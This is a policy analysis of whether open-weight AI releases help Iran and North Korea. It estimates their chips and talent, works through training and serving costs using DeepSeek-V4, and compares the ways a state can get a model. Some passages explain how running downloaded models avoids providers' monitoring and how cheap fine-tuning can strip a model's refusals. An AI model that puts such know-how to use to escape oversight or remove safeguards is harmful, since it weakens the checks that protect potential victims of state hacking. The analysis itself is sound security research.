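# Does open release of capable AI models help states such as Iran and North Korea?

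## The question and the terms needed to answer it

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone can download and run it. Whoever has a copy can then use it without the developer's consent or knowledge. DeepSeek and Alibaba in China publish models this way, as do Meta and OpenAI in the United States. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimated that the best open-weight models are less than a year behind the best models that companies keep to themselves. The governments of North Korea and Iran can also download open-weight models, even though the United States and its allies try to keep advanced technology from both countries.

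Governments and companies disagree over whether to restrict such releases. Lawfare, a US site on law and national security, reported in September 2026 that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said sanctions were "on the table" in the dispute over Chinese open models, and that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations had signed a letter against broad restrictions. This debate is mainly about China. Smaller and more isolated states need separate treatment because their starting position is different.

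Sanctioned states such as North Korea and Iran are usually thought to have some AI chips but few AI researchers. If a foreign company publishes a capable model, their engineers can have it on their own machines within a day. They can use it to write code and to translate or sift documents without an account or an internet connection, and nobody outside the building has a record of what they asked. They can also retrain it to stop refusing certain requests, copy it to other offices, and keep it permanently.

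Downloading a model does not enable Iran or North Korea to build the next one, because the download does not include the team that built it or, usually, the training data. It also does not include chips, so the number of copies they can run at once depends on the hardware they already have. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) noted in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that expertise and the price of computing can remain barriers even when the weights are free.

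It is harder to say how much of Tuesday's gain is new. If the engineers were already using an equally good foreign chatbot under a false name on Monday, most of the gain may not be new.

### What a model is, and who holds it

A modern AI model is a network of simple units, and its weights are the strengths of the connections between them. To train the model, the developer runs an enormous number of examples through the network, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the weights after each error. Bengio and colleagues report that the first stage of training a leading model uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and that building such a system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

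Running the finished model to get an answer is called inference, and one answer takes a tiny fraction of the computing power used in training. Many answers add up, though, and recent models that work through long intermediate steps need more per answer than older ones did. Fine-tuning takes an amount in between. It is further training of a finished model on a small amount of data, to make it better at one job or to undo something its developer put in, such as its tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model therefore pays only for the cheap stages, fine-tuning and inference, because the publisher has already paid for the expensive initial training.

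The developer of a closed model keeps the weights. Customers use the model through an app or through an API, which lets their own software send requests to the provider's machines. Access varies among both open and closed models, and some developers of closed models let customers fine-tune them under supervision. The important distinction is whether the weights can be downloaded.

"Open-weight" is also narrower than "open-source". *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that nobody can rebuild a model from scratch without the training code and data, which most "open" releases leave out. This hardly matters to a state that wants to use a model, but it matters a good deal to one that wants to learn how to build its own. Licences make little difference to either. The paper cites allegations that Chinese users used Meta's models for military purposes, which Meta's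 licence forbade.

### What a provider can see and stop

A company that serves a closed model runs every request on its own machines, so it can log requests, block some of them and close accounts. According to its *Threat Intelligence* page, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, investigates suspicious activity, works out who is behind it where the evidence allows, bans the accounts, tightens its safeguards and, when relevant, tells governments what it found.

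A provider can even withdraw a model altogether. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export its models Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

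The publisher of a model's weights cannot cut off a user who has already downloaded them. A hosting site can delete the files, which is a real obstacle for casual users, but saved copies keep working. The publisher also does not see the requests users send to the model. Kapoor and colleagues distinguish three places where a downloaded model may run: the user's own hardware, a general cloud service, or a platform that specialises in hosting models. The operator of such a platform knows which model it is serving and could help the developer watch for abuse. A state that runs the model on its own hardware avoids this monitoring.

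OpenAI and Microsoft found state hackers using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 and disrupted their operations. NTIA's *Geopolitical Considerations*, part of a 2024 report by the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, cites OpenAI's argument that if the weights had been public, the hackers could have run the models themselves without dealing with the developer.

Providers can't detect all misuse, though. Either a defender or an attacker might ask a model to find a flaw in a piece of software, and Kapoor and colleagues doubt that providers can reliably tell the two apart.

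Published cases of misuse will lean towards closed models, whatever the true proportions are, because developers can see how those models are used. The Washington Institute's *Iran and the AI Threats We Cannot See*, a November 2026 analysis by Hamdi Malik, notes that Anthropic could detect and cut off Iranian users of Claude because Claude is a closed model. If they had done the same work on a downloaded model, its developer could not have detected it.

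### Five routes and four measures

A state that wants a capable AI model can get one in five ways:

1. It can train a model at home, with its own chips, data and researchers.
2. It can use a foreign closed service, if necessary under false identities or through intermediaries.
3. It can steal a closed model's weights, or copy part of the model's ability by distillation, which means training another model on its answers.
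4. It can get help from an ally, in the form of models, chips or training. For North Korea and Iran that mainly means Russia and China.
5. It can download an open-weight model.

These ways of obtaining a model overlap in practice. A state that distils a closed model needs another model to train on the closed model's answers, and that can be a downloaded one. Fine-tuning a downloaded model at home combines a download with domestic training.

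This report compares the routes on four measures. Capability is what the state can do with the model on a particular task. Cost covers money, chips and skilled people, who may be the scarcest of the three. Delay is the time between an ability first existing anywhere in the world and the state having it. Visibility is how much outsiders can learn about what the state is doing, which affects their chances of interrupting it.

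A route can be useful without being best on all four criteria. A working account with a closed provider gives immediate, cheap access to the newest public models, but every request passes through a foreign company's computers. A downloaded model is usually some months older and needs local hardware, but its use is almost invisible to outsiders. Which is better depends on the purpose, because a provider's log of requests matters little to someone translating newspapers and a great deal to someone planning an attack.

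### The marginal effect

What open release adds to a state's capability is the best the state can do with open models minus the best it can do without them. Call that the marginal effect:

marginal effect = best result using all five routes − best result using the other four

The result cannot be negative, because a state can ignore a model it has no use for. It depends as much on the second term as on the first. A very capable open model adds nothing if the state already has something as good from elsewhere, and a mediocre one adds a lot if the state has nothing else.

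The marginal effect of an open release can be very different from how much the model is used. In an invented example, a hacking unit writes deceptive emails in English to get foreign office workers to open an infected file. Its staff can write 50 convincing emails a day by hand, or 400 with a closed chatbot that they reach through borrowed accounts. They can also write 400 with an open model on the unit's own server, and they use it for every email because they don't have to keep accounts alive. An investigator who got hold of the server would find that the open model was behind all 400 emails and might blame its release for the extra 350. But if nobody had published that model or any like it, the unit would have gone back to the chatbot and still written 400 emails a day, so the marginal effect of the release is 400 − 400 = 0.

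If the chatbot's provider gets better at spotting the unit, and the unit loses one working day in four to bans, the fallback drops to an average of 300 emails a day. The marginal effect then rises to 100, even though the open model has not changed.

Even in the original version, release adds zero only when measured by output. The unit left a list of its targets with a foreign company while it used the chatbot, but it leaves none when it runs a model on its own server. Release therefore added no capability but made the unit much harder to monitor, and a single figure would hide that difference. Rare use can matter too. A state might run an open model once, for a job that every provider refuses and its own staff cannot do, and gain more from that than the email unit gains in a year.

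### Where this way of asking comes from

Kapoor and colleagues brought this comparison into the debate over open models in February 2024, under the name "marginal risk". They meant the added risk to society from anyone deliberately misusing open models, compared with closed models or older technology such as web search. Their method has six steps. The analyst identifies the threat and who would carry it out, describes the risk that exists without open models, and describes the defences already in place. The analyst then gives evidence that open models add to that risk, assesses how easily defenders could adapt, and states the assumptions and uncertainties.

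They checked seven earlier studies against these steps and found six incomplete. They stressed that this did not make the studies wrong, but none of the six could show by itself that open models had raised the risk. In their own analysis of two cases, they judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, since attackers already had tools for this. They considered the marginal risk considerable for faked sexual images of real people, because open models fine-tuned for the purpose make it much easier for non-experts to produce pictures of a chosen person, and users can easily get round an open model's guardrails.

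The conclusion about software flaws applies to the models of early 2024. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes hackers whose AI agents carried out much of an intrusion, from reconnaissance to data theft. The hackers used Claude, a closed model, so these cases are better evidence of what AI adds to hacking than of what open release adds.

The calculation is different when the adversary is a state. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) criticises developers for often leaving the adversary vague when they test for misuse, and proposes describing it by its technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A state will usually have more of these than a lone criminal. That gives it better alternatives to an open model, which lowers the marginal effect, but also lets it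 do more with the model, which raises the effect. I see no way to tell in general which of these influences is larger.

The choice of baseline matters just as much. OpenAI ran a version of the subtraction on its gpt-oss models before publishing them in August 2025. Its paper *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) compared gpt-oss with three Chinese open models and with a "helpful-only" version of the closed model o3, which stood in for the most an attacker could get out of a closed service by trickery. Zhang reports that on a test of practical biological knowledge the larger gpt-oss model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed model, and that leading Chinese open models performed comparably. OpenAI nonetheless concluded that release could add some biological capability. Using o3 as the baseline assumes that the attacker can get past every safeguard on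 the closed service. Someone who cannot do that has a much weaker alternative and gains more from the release.

Including other open models in the baseline also changes the question to how much one more release adds, rather than how much open release adds overall. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases can build up over successive releases into a large one, even if each looks acceptable. For example, ten successive models could each add very little to the one before and still leave a state with all ten far ahead of a state with none. The marginal effect defined above includes this build-up because its baseline has no open models.

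Few people have measured the marginal risk of open models. NTIA wrote in 2024 that the marginal risk from these models to military and intelligence research overall was unknown, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with what was already available.

### Three answers

People argue from three main positions. The first is that open release gives these states the results of research and training runs they could not carry out themselves. Malik, writing for the Washington Institute, leans towards this view on Iran and puts most weight on the loss of outside monitoring. The second is that these states would get the same help without open release. NTIA concluded from the hackers OpenAI had caught that adversaries may use closed models even when open ones are available. The third is that if one country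 withholds its models, another will publish similar ones. An August 2026 article in Just Security argues that shutting down American open releases would probably not slow China and would steer the rest of the world towards Chinese models.

Whether release gives a state something scarce or merely something convenient depends on how well the state would do without it, and evidence can in principle settle that. The argument about other publishers could hold whether the marginal effect of release is large or zero. It bears on whether one government acting alone could reduce that effect.

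## How much computing power and research talent North Korea and Iran have

How well North Korea or Iran would do without open models depends first on the computing power and research talent it has at home. Outsiders can confirm only a handful of old chips in North Korea, but the country has many capable programmers. Iran is harder to judge because most public claims about its hardware come from its own officials. Iran does have researchers, but those officials worry about keeping them in the country.

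"Talent" covers three kinds of skill that don't always go together. Research talent is the ability to devise new models and train them from scratch. Engineering talent is the ability to adapt a finished model to a task, for instance by fine-tuning it, connecting it to other software or making it run on a modest machine. Operational talent is knowing how to break into a cryptocurrency exchange or get hired under a false name, and seeing where AI would help. A downloaded model mostly replaces research talent, so the state still has to supply the other two.

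Bengio and colleagues reported that leading developers train their models on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. South Korea gives a national comparison. Lee Jeong-han reported in *글로벌 존재감 키우는 ‘韓 AI’… 기술 독자성·인프라 구축 시급* (이, 2026) that Nvidia agreed in late 2025 to supply 260,000 of its newest GPUs to the South Korean government and companies such as Samsung and Hyundai, including 50,000 for the government.

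### North Korea's chips

North Korean scientists name their equipment in their papers, and the Institute for National Security Strategy (INSS), a South Korean think tank tied to the country's intelligence service, has been collecting these details. Park Kwang-ha (박, 2026) summarised its November 2026 findings in *INSS "북한 AI '지혜의 샘', 해외모델 개조했을 것"*. Researchers at Kim Il Sung University used four Titan XP graphics cards, which Nvidia released in 2017, for a 2022 paper. Researchers at the mathematics institute of the State Academy of Sciences used one Tesla P100, a card from 2016, for a 2025 paper. INSS concluded that North Korean researchers train on one to four Nvidia cards that came out five to nine years earlier. INSS believes the most they have managed to train on their own is a small model that helps a computer read handwriting.

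INSS also estimated that four such cards would need decades to train a conversational model from scratch. A rough calculation agrees. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for every token, a token being a word or part of one. Meta's smallest Llama 2 model, a modest chatbot by the standards of 2023, has 7 billion weights and learned from 2 trillion tokens:

6 × 7 billion × 2 trillion ≈ 8.4 × 10²² operations

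Four Titan XPs together perform at most about 48 trillion operations a second, so the job would take them 55 years even at constant full speed. One H100, the data-centre chip Nvidia launched in 2022, is about twenty times as fast as all four combined.

According to Park, the card that INSS found in North Korean papers was the GeForce RTX 2070, a mid-range gaming card that Nvidia has sold since October 2018. Many news stories got this detail, which came from an earlier INSS report of 30 November 2025, wrong. For example, Patrick wrote in *North Korea weaponizes banned Nvidia GPUs in push to steal more crypto* that North Korea was using "RTX 2700" cards. Nvidia has never sold a card with that name, and someone almost certainly swapped two digits.

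The RTX 2070 went on sale ten months after the UN Security Council banned the supply of computer parts to North Korea in December 2017, so North Korean researchers must have got one after the ban. They may have got it abroad, though, since a paper that lists the card doesn't show which country the computer was in, and many North Korean scientists work with colleagues in China.

With so little hardware, North Korean researchers have concentrated on programs that can run on it. INSS traced this work back to the late 1990s, according to MLex's *North Korea's AI research heightens cyber risks, South Korean institute warns* (2025). It includes face recognition, tracking several moving objects at once, speech synthesis and accent analysis, all with lightweight algorithms that need little power or data. In a June 2026 follow-up, INSS added to the list of hardware chips from Qualcomm, which is best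 known for phone processors. INSS concluded that North Korea uses this older equipment to apply AI to military, surveillance and cyber purposes, according to NK News' *North Korea uses older Nvidia, Qualcomm tech to boost AI capabilities* (2026). Anyone with the papers can verify the card names, but the military purposes are a South Korean estimate.

### Smuggled chips, rented chips and electricity

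Published papers show what computing hardware universities have, but hacking units and weapons laboratories don't publish, and they are the most likely buyers of anything better. Daily NK's *North Korea smuggles high-end computers and GPUs from China for hacking* (January 2026) reported that North Korean trading companies in China were shipping in processors, memory and graphics cards, including top-of-the-line GPUs for state agencies. Daily NK is a Seoul news organisation with informants in and around North Korea. Its source said that the powerful agencies in charge of hacking teams and military research usually place such orders. Chinese customs won't clear sanctioned goods, so the companies smuggle them over the border from Liaoning and Jilin provinces.

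The only source for all of this is one unnamed person, who gave no quantities or model names. The quantity matters because even a fairly small shipment would let North Korea train a chatbot, which the papers suggest it cannot do. A hundred H100s, which would fit in the back of a van, could train the Llama-sized model above in about 25 days at 40% of their nominal speed. North Korea would still be far behind the companies that train on a thousand times as many chips, and its model would be far worse than the open models it can download.

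North Korea could afford cutting-edge GPUs. Daily NK put the price of one at tens of thousands of dollars, so a hundred would cost perhaps $3 million and ten thousand perhaps $300 million. The analytics firm Chainalysis estimated that North Korean hackers stole about $2.02 billion in cryptocurrency between January and early December 2025, according to Asia News Network's *North Korea leads global crypto hacks with $2 billion in 2025* (2025). The regime can't turn all of that into cash, and it also has missiles to pay for, but price is hardly what stops it from building a small cluster. Getting thousands of matching chips and their networking equipment across a border is probably harder than paying for them.

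A state can also rent chips that it cannot import. Hyuk Kim, who studies North Korean AI for the analysis site 38 North, has urged cloud companies to vet their customers more strictly for this reason, according to hi-tech.ua's *North Korea is likely using artificial intelligence and cloud services*. He did not document a case of North Koreans training a model on rented machines. However, thousands of North Korean IT workers hold remote jobs with foreign companies under false identities, and someone who can pass an employer's checks can probably open a cloud account too. As with a closed model, the provider can still see how much a customer uses and close the account.

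Electricity is a minor constraint on North Korean AI, at least at the scale that outsiders have seen. Yoon Hoon-hee's *김정은 시대 북한의 사이버-AI 국가전략* (윤, 2025) lists energy among the structural limits, along with hardware and a shortage of data caused by the country's closed network. Four Titan XPs draw about one kilowatt, less than an electric kettle. A hundred H100s, with their servers and cooling, would need roughly 140 kilowatts, which a large diesel generator can provide. The project would start to compete with factories for power only at around ten thousand chips, which would draw 14 megawatts day and night. The shortage of data may be more serious. Most North Koreans cannot reach the global internet, so their own network holds only a small fraction of the text that foreign developers train on, although the few people with outside access could copy a great deal.

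### North Korea's researchers

North Korea has spent more than a decade setting up AI institutions. It founded an Artificial Intelligence Research Institute in 2013 and moved it into a new Ministry of Information Industry in 2021, according to 38 North's *North Korea’s Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024). It created the ministry partly because agencies had been competing with one another instead of cooperating. Kim Il Sung University opened a high-technology centre in 2014. In July 2025 the ruling party's newspaper announced new AI departments at universities, according to The Korea Daily's *North Korea to launch AI education through new university programs*. South Korea's intelligence service told legislators in October 2026 that the North had also created a body to direct AI for defence, according to Song Ji-won's *국정원 "北, 국방 AI 기술 육성 총괄조직 신설"* (송, 2026).

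New institutes and departments show what the leadership wants, but they are weak evidence of how good the staff are. State media are no better a guide. In *北, 올해 '최우수 정보기술' 10개 선정...인공지능(AI) 두각*, Lee Young-jong (이, 2026) reported that the regime's 2026 list of its ten best IT organisations includes Kim Il Sung University and Kim Chaek University of Technology and highlights their AI work, but here the government is praising its own institutions. It was still selective. Park notes that the country's first public chatbot, which Kim Il Sung University's AI faculty helped to build, did not make the state's list of ten outstanding IT products.

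Papers in international journals are a better test. 38 North's *North Korea's International Network for Artificial Intelligence Research* searched a database of peer-reviewed literature for about 800 technical terms and found 161 North Korean publications from 2017 to 2023 that might involve AI. The world total was over 2.5 million, including about 860,000 from China. North Korea ranked 145th of 160 countries, level with Togo.

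The count is rough. Kim's list of terms includes general statistical methods, so some of the 161 papers have little to do with AI. The database also leaves out secret work and domestic publications such as the *Journal of Kim Il Sung University*, which often carry AI research. A country could keep a strong programme completely secret, but it would find it difficult to keep up with the field, because researchers learn much of their craft by having outsiders criticise and build on their work.

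North Korean scientists do get some of that contact, despite a UN ban on scientific cooperation since November 2016. Kim found that they had co-authors at 45 universities and institutes in at least 12 countries. Roughly 70 of the papers had Chinese co-authors, and several of the most active Chinese universities are in the north-east, close to the North Korean border. Many of the papers with other countries had little or nothing to do with AI. Kim saw no sign that the collaborations had direct military uses, though he warned that the know-how could be transferred to military work.

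Two of the papers he describes in detail give an idea of the level of North Korean research. In 2017 two North Koreans and colleagues in China and the United States used a neural network to control the speed of an electric motor without a sensor, for use in the joints of industrial robots. One of the North Koreans had earned his doctorate at Northeastern University in China. The same grants had funded a paper published in 2016, so the project may have begun before the ban. In 2019 two scientists in Pyongyang and one at an American university's campus in South Korea worked on software that reads printed Chinese characters. They used nearest-neighbour matching and decision trees, which are textbook methods decades older than the paper.

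This is competent applied work, and some of it may be useful in a factory or a drone, but it is very far from designing large language models. Of the three kinds of talent, North Korea most clearly lacks research talent. The shortage of chips makes this worse, because researchers can't learn to train large models on a single graphics card from 2016.

### North Korea's engineers and hackers

North Korea looks much stronger at using existing technology. It identifies mathematically gifted children through regional competitions and sends them to special high schools, and many go on to Kim Chaek University. NK Insider's *Overseas experts worry how North Korea might use AI* describes such students' success in a contest where the winner scored a perfect 800 points. A defector quoted there thought the difficulties would be exchanging ideas with foreigners, internet access and high-performance hardware,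 and did not mention a shortage of able people. However, the nuclear programme recruits from the same schools, so AI laboratories have to compete with it for talent.

The jobs that North Korean programmers get at foreign companies are some evidence of their ability. *Algorithms of Evasion* (Arnold, 2026), a study for the British defence institute RUSI, describes how North Korea sent thousands of IT workers into remote jobs after the pandemic closed its other sources of income. The US government estimated in 2022 that one worker could earn up to $300,000 a year. One American accomplice helped such workers get jobs at 309 US companies. The workers now also use AI to write their applications and alter their faces in video interviews, so a job offer is weaker evidence of ability than it once was. Even so, a workforce of this size must contain a good number of people who can set up and modify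 software.

At least one hacking group has applied that skill to AI models. Genians, a South Korean security company, reported in August 2026 that the state-backed group Kimsuky was running language models offline on its own systems, according to The Block's *North Korea's Kimsuky integrates AI into cyberattacks targeting crypto and finance* (2026). Genians also found tools for building AI agents on servers that it linked to the group. According to Bonik Barta's *North Korean hacking group builds AI tools for cyberattacks, report says*, the company concluded that Kimsuky was learning to fit existing models into malware development, data analysis and automated attacks. These findings come from one private company, and outsiders have not been able to inspect the servers. If Genians is right, the group has engineers who can adapt a model and hardware that can run one.

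The evidence of operational skill is clearer. Chainalysis attributed nearly 60% of the cryptocurrency stolen worldwide in 2025 to North Korea and found that the hackers were carrying out fewer, larger thefts. They now routinely use AI for tasks from researching targets to writing malicious code, which lets small teams attempt more, according to *北 해킹조직, 악성코드 제작에도 AI 활용…사이버 공격 고도화 우려* (2026), a report in the South Korean business daily Edaily (이데일리).

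North Korea has few known chips and lacks only one kind of talent, so the premise that it has chips but lacks talent is wrong on both counts. It has people who can put a model to use but no proven means of producing a good one, which makes finished models more valuable to it than the premise suggests. A state with no engineers would get little from a downloaded model, and a state with strong researchers and a large cluster could make its own.

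### Iran's chips

Iran's government says it is building a national "GPU farm", a shared cluster for training AI models. Hossein Afshin, the vice president for science and technology, told reporters that the state had already obtained the equipment and would have every GPU running by late September, according to Iran Daily's *Iran to launch national GPU farm for AI training by late September*. He allowed for "a slight delay due to the country's circumstances". The farm is meant to support a national AI platform and an AI assistant.

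That deadline has passed, and even if Afshin had met it, the announcement would be of limited use because he did not give the number or type of GPUs. A "farm" could mean fifty gaming cards or several thousand data-centre chips, which would have well over a thousand times the computing power. Fifty gaming cards would let Iranian engineers run and fine-tune small models. With a few thousand H100s, they could train a model like the small Llama in a day or so and attempt much larger ones. The farm is best treated as an official promise until someone outside the government can count the machines or Iranian researchers publish work that would have needed them.

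US export rules bar the sale of advanced Nvidia GPUs to Iran, but Iranian buyers have long experience getting banned goods and could have bought the chips the same way. Arnold describes how they route controlled equipment through third countries and mislabel it to get it past export officials. They increasingly pay in cryptocurrency. In one case, an Iranian company that makes navigation modules for military drones used Tether, a digital currency tied to the dollar, to avoid banks.

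These methods would also work for graphics cards, but they suit small shipments better than large ones, and they would make the cards more expensive because each middleman charges for the risk. Clusters like the one Nvidia is supplying to South Korea come with special networking equipment, technical support and replacements for chips that fail. A smuggler can deliver the hardware, but the buyer has to run it without the manufacturer's help.

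Iran's government cannot easily rent computing power, because American sanctions bar US cloud companies from serving it. Its agencies would need a front company abroad or a provider that ignores the sanctions. Iran has also had to ration electricity in recent summers. Power cuts leave chips idle, so the state gets fewer hours of work from any chips it bought at smugglers' prices. A power cut need not ruin a training run, because developers regularly save copies of a half-trained model and can restart from the last one.

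### Iran's researchers

Afshin cited rankings as evidence of Iranian talent. He said that Iran had risen from 33rd to 30th in the world in the Nature Index, and he credited professors, doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers. The index is public, so anyone can check the figure, but it does not measure AI talent. It counts articles in selected natural science and health science journals, and a country can climb by doing good chemistry. Afshin also said that Iran ranked somewhere between 14th and 17th in its "region", close to Turkey and Saudi Arabia. That range seems odd for a country ranked 30th in the world, and he did not say which ranking he meant.

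Iran ranks around 30th in the world for natural science in the index, so it has working universities and a supply of people with advanced mathematical training who can move into AI. North Korea's 161 papers in seven years suggest that it has no comparable research base. The two figures come from different databases and cover different fields, so a precise comparison isn't possible, but the gap between the countries is probably real.

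Iran's government has also announced free AI courses for about 2 million students, with recorded versions for everyone else. If even a small share of the students finish, Iran will have many more people who can use AI tools and some who can adapt a model. Introductory courses do not produce people who can design one, because that takes years of practice alongside experienced researchers, on computers large enough for serious experiments.

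While defending the courses, Afshin said that when people feel they can get all the training they need inside the country, "an environment will be created for them to remain". His other statements all present Iran as advancing, so he has no reason to invent a problem with emigration, and this remark deserves more trust than the rankings do. It also suggests that Iran's shortage of researchers is due to emigration. Its universities can educate them, but some of the best then leave for places with better pay, better equipment and easier contact with foreign colleagues. Foreign companies most want to hire the people who know how to train large models.

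Iran seems better off for engineers and operators. A company that can build navigation modules for drones employs people who can write demanding software and make it run on small devices, a skill much like fitting an AI model onto limited hardware. Iranian state-linked hackers have also been active against foreign targets for well over a decade. The premise of a state with chips but no talent therefore fits Iran poorly, though for different reasons than for North Korea. Iran probably has more people able to train a model than machines for them to use, but this is a guess because the size of the GPU farm is unknown.

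## Training a model at home compared with running someone else's

Even with enough chips and researchers, Iran or North Korea would need many months to build its own capable model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes in unusual detail how the company built two open-weight models. The larger one, V4-Pro, roughly matched the best open models of the time in DeepSeek's own tests. The smaller one, V4-Flash, is much cheaper to run.

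### From raw text to a finished model

Training a model starts with collecting text. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, or very roughly 25 trillion words, from web pages, computer code, mathematics, scientific papers and other long documents. Anyone with a good connection can download public collections of web pages, and that much text fits on a dozen or so large hard disks. Deciding what to keep is harder. DeepSeek filters out pages generated from templates, since a model can deteriorate if it trains on too many of them, and it has refined its filters over several generations of models. The main limit at this stage is skilled people, although North Korea would also have trouble collecting the text.

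In the longest stage, pre-training, the developer runs all this text through the model on hundreds or thousands of chips at once. The chips constantly exchange results, so a slow link or a single faulty chip can hold up the rest. Chips are the limit at this stage for a sanctioned state, which would have to smuggle in about a thousand and keep them all working for months.

Training a large model also requires people who can fix problems during the run. DeepSeek had trained several large models before V4, but V4's error still kept jumping suddenly, which engineers call a loss spike. DeepSeek's engineers restarted from an earlier saved copy, but the spikes returned. They eventually traced them to extreme values in one type of layer and found two remedies. They capped those values, and after each spike they temporarily had the part of the model that routes data between sub-networks use a slightly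 older copy of the weights. DeepSeek published both remedies and said it did not fully understand why they worked.

Any team can copy these fixes, but its next run may fail in a new way, and the team will then need some of the few people who have seen large runs fail. DeepSeek's report on its previous generation, DeepSeek-V3, lists well over a hundred authors.

A model fresh from pre-training can continue a piece of text but is not much use as an assistant. DeepSeek therefore trained separate specialist versions for areas such as mathematics, coding and following instructions. Each specialist first learned from good examples, then practised by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a scoring system rates the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make good attempts more likely. Finally, DeepSeek trained a single model to imitate all the specialists. This post-training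 also takes chips, but it is harder to find people who can write good tasks and build scoring systems that the model cannot exploit.

### Three rules of thumb

Three short formulas, the first of them already used above for North Korea's cards, give the approximate cost of training and running a model:

operations to train ≈ 6 × N × D

operations to run ≈ 2 × N for each token

memory to hold the model ≈ P × b

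An operation is one multiplication or addition. N is the number of weights the model uses on each token, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. P is the total number of weights, or parameters, and b is the number of bytes per weight.

The 2 comes from the one multiplication and one addition that each weight takes part in for every token. Training repeats that calculation, then works backwards through the network to find how each weight contributed to the error. The backward step takes about twice as much calculation, which adds 4 and brings the total to 6. Both formulas leave out the work of comparing tokens with one another, so they underestimate the computation needed for very long documents.

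N and P are the same in a simple model, but they differ greatly in a "mixture of experts", the design most large open-weight models now use. Each layer of V4-Pro has 384 small sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only six of them, plus one that every token uses. The model therefore uses only 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion weights on any one token, which greatly reduces the calculation needed. The machine still has to hold all 1.6 trillion in memory, because the next token may need different experts.

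Developers can partly choose b, the number of bytes per weight. Two used to be normal, but DeepSeek stores the experts' weights in half a byte each and trained the model to work with the coarser rounding.

### DeepSeek-V4 as a worked example

Training V4-Pro took roughly this many operations:

6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴

DeepSeek published how long DeepSeek-V3 took to train, which makes it possible to estimate the chip time for V4-Pro. *DeepResearchEval* (2026), a paper on checking AI-written research reports, quotes the V3 figure as 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower links between chips. By the same formula, V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third as many as V4-Pro. If DeepSeek used its chips equally well both times, V4-Pro needed about 8.2 million chip-hours.

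| | DeepSeek-V3 | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total weights (P) | 671 billion | 284 billion | 1.6 trillion |
| Weights used per token (N) | 37 billion | 13 billion | 49 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 14.8 trillion | 32 trillion | 33 trillion |
| Operations to train | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Chip-hours to train | 2.8 million (published) | 2.1 million (estimate) | 8.2 million (estimate) |
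| Time on 1,000 chips | 116 days | 88 days | 343 days |
| 80-gigabyte cards to hold the weights | 9 | 2 | 11 |

The last row assumes one byte per weight for V3 and DeepSeek's compact format for the V4 models. V4-Flash would fit on two cards, but with almost no memory left for the text it is processing, so four would be more practical. V4-Pro would probably need sixteen.

Even so, a state can run V4-Pro on two ordinary AI servers, while training it would take a thousand chips for most of a year. With a hundred chips, which would fit in a van, training would take more than nine years. By then, DeepSeek and its competitors would have published several better models that the state could have downloaded instead.

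The final training run costs surprisingly little. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026) priced its own GPU time at $2 an hour, close to the typical rental price in 2026. At that rate, V4-Pro's run would have cost about $16 million and V3's about $5.6 million. The V3 figure leaves out earlier research and trial runs, as DeepSeek's report made clear, although it became famous as the price of the model. The *International AI Safety Report* estimates that building a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars. That estimate is much higher partly because leading systems are larger, and probably also because their developers pay for many failed experiments. A newcomer would presumably have more failures than DeepSeek.

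### What fine-tuning and everyday use cost

Fine-tuning is cheap enough for a university department. *TokenSeek* (2026) fine-tuned two very small open models, with half a billion and one billion weights, and in the basic set-up each took less than half an hour on one Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip from 2020. Larger models need more computation, but still a modest amount. The training formula gives 6 × 13 billion × 100 million ≈ 7.8 × 10¹⁸ operations for fine-tuning V4-Flash on 100 million tokens, a generous amount for a single purpose. That is about three millionths of its original training, or seven chip-hours at V3's efficiency. A real team would work less efficiently and try many versions, but the work would still cost thousands of dollars at most.

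Memory is a bigger obstacle. To change every weight, the machine must store the weights, the pending correction to each one and a running record of past corrections. A common method takes about 16 bytes per weight in all, so V4-Flash would need 4.5 terabytes, or 57 cards of 80 gigabytes each, and V4-Pro would need 320 such cards. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes training all the weights of the DeepSeek-V4 models on a large cluster of Huawei's Ascend chips. Most users instead leave the downloaded weights unchanged and train a small set of extra ones, which takes little more memory than running the model. This is often enough to change a model's tone or stop it refusing requests, but it works less well for teaching the model a large body of new knowledge.

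Serving a model to thousands of people takes more hardware than running it for one, though far less than training it. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) reports tests on one server with four MI250s, chips that AMD introduced in 2021. The server produced about 89 tokens a second for one user and 1,327 for 64 users at once, or about 21 for each of them, which is several times faster than most people read. It could also process long documents at about 10,000 tokens a second.

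Suppose a ministry has 5,000 staff who each send ten requests a day, and each request uses 2,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. One server would need ten and a half hours to write the answers and nearly three to read the requests. Two servers could handle this load in an eight-hour working day if the requests arrived evenly. Five servers, with 20 five-year-old chips in total, would leave room for the morning rush. The known North Korean equipment falls well short of this. Its four Titan XP cards have 48 gigabytes of memory in total, about a third of what V4-Flash needs just to load.

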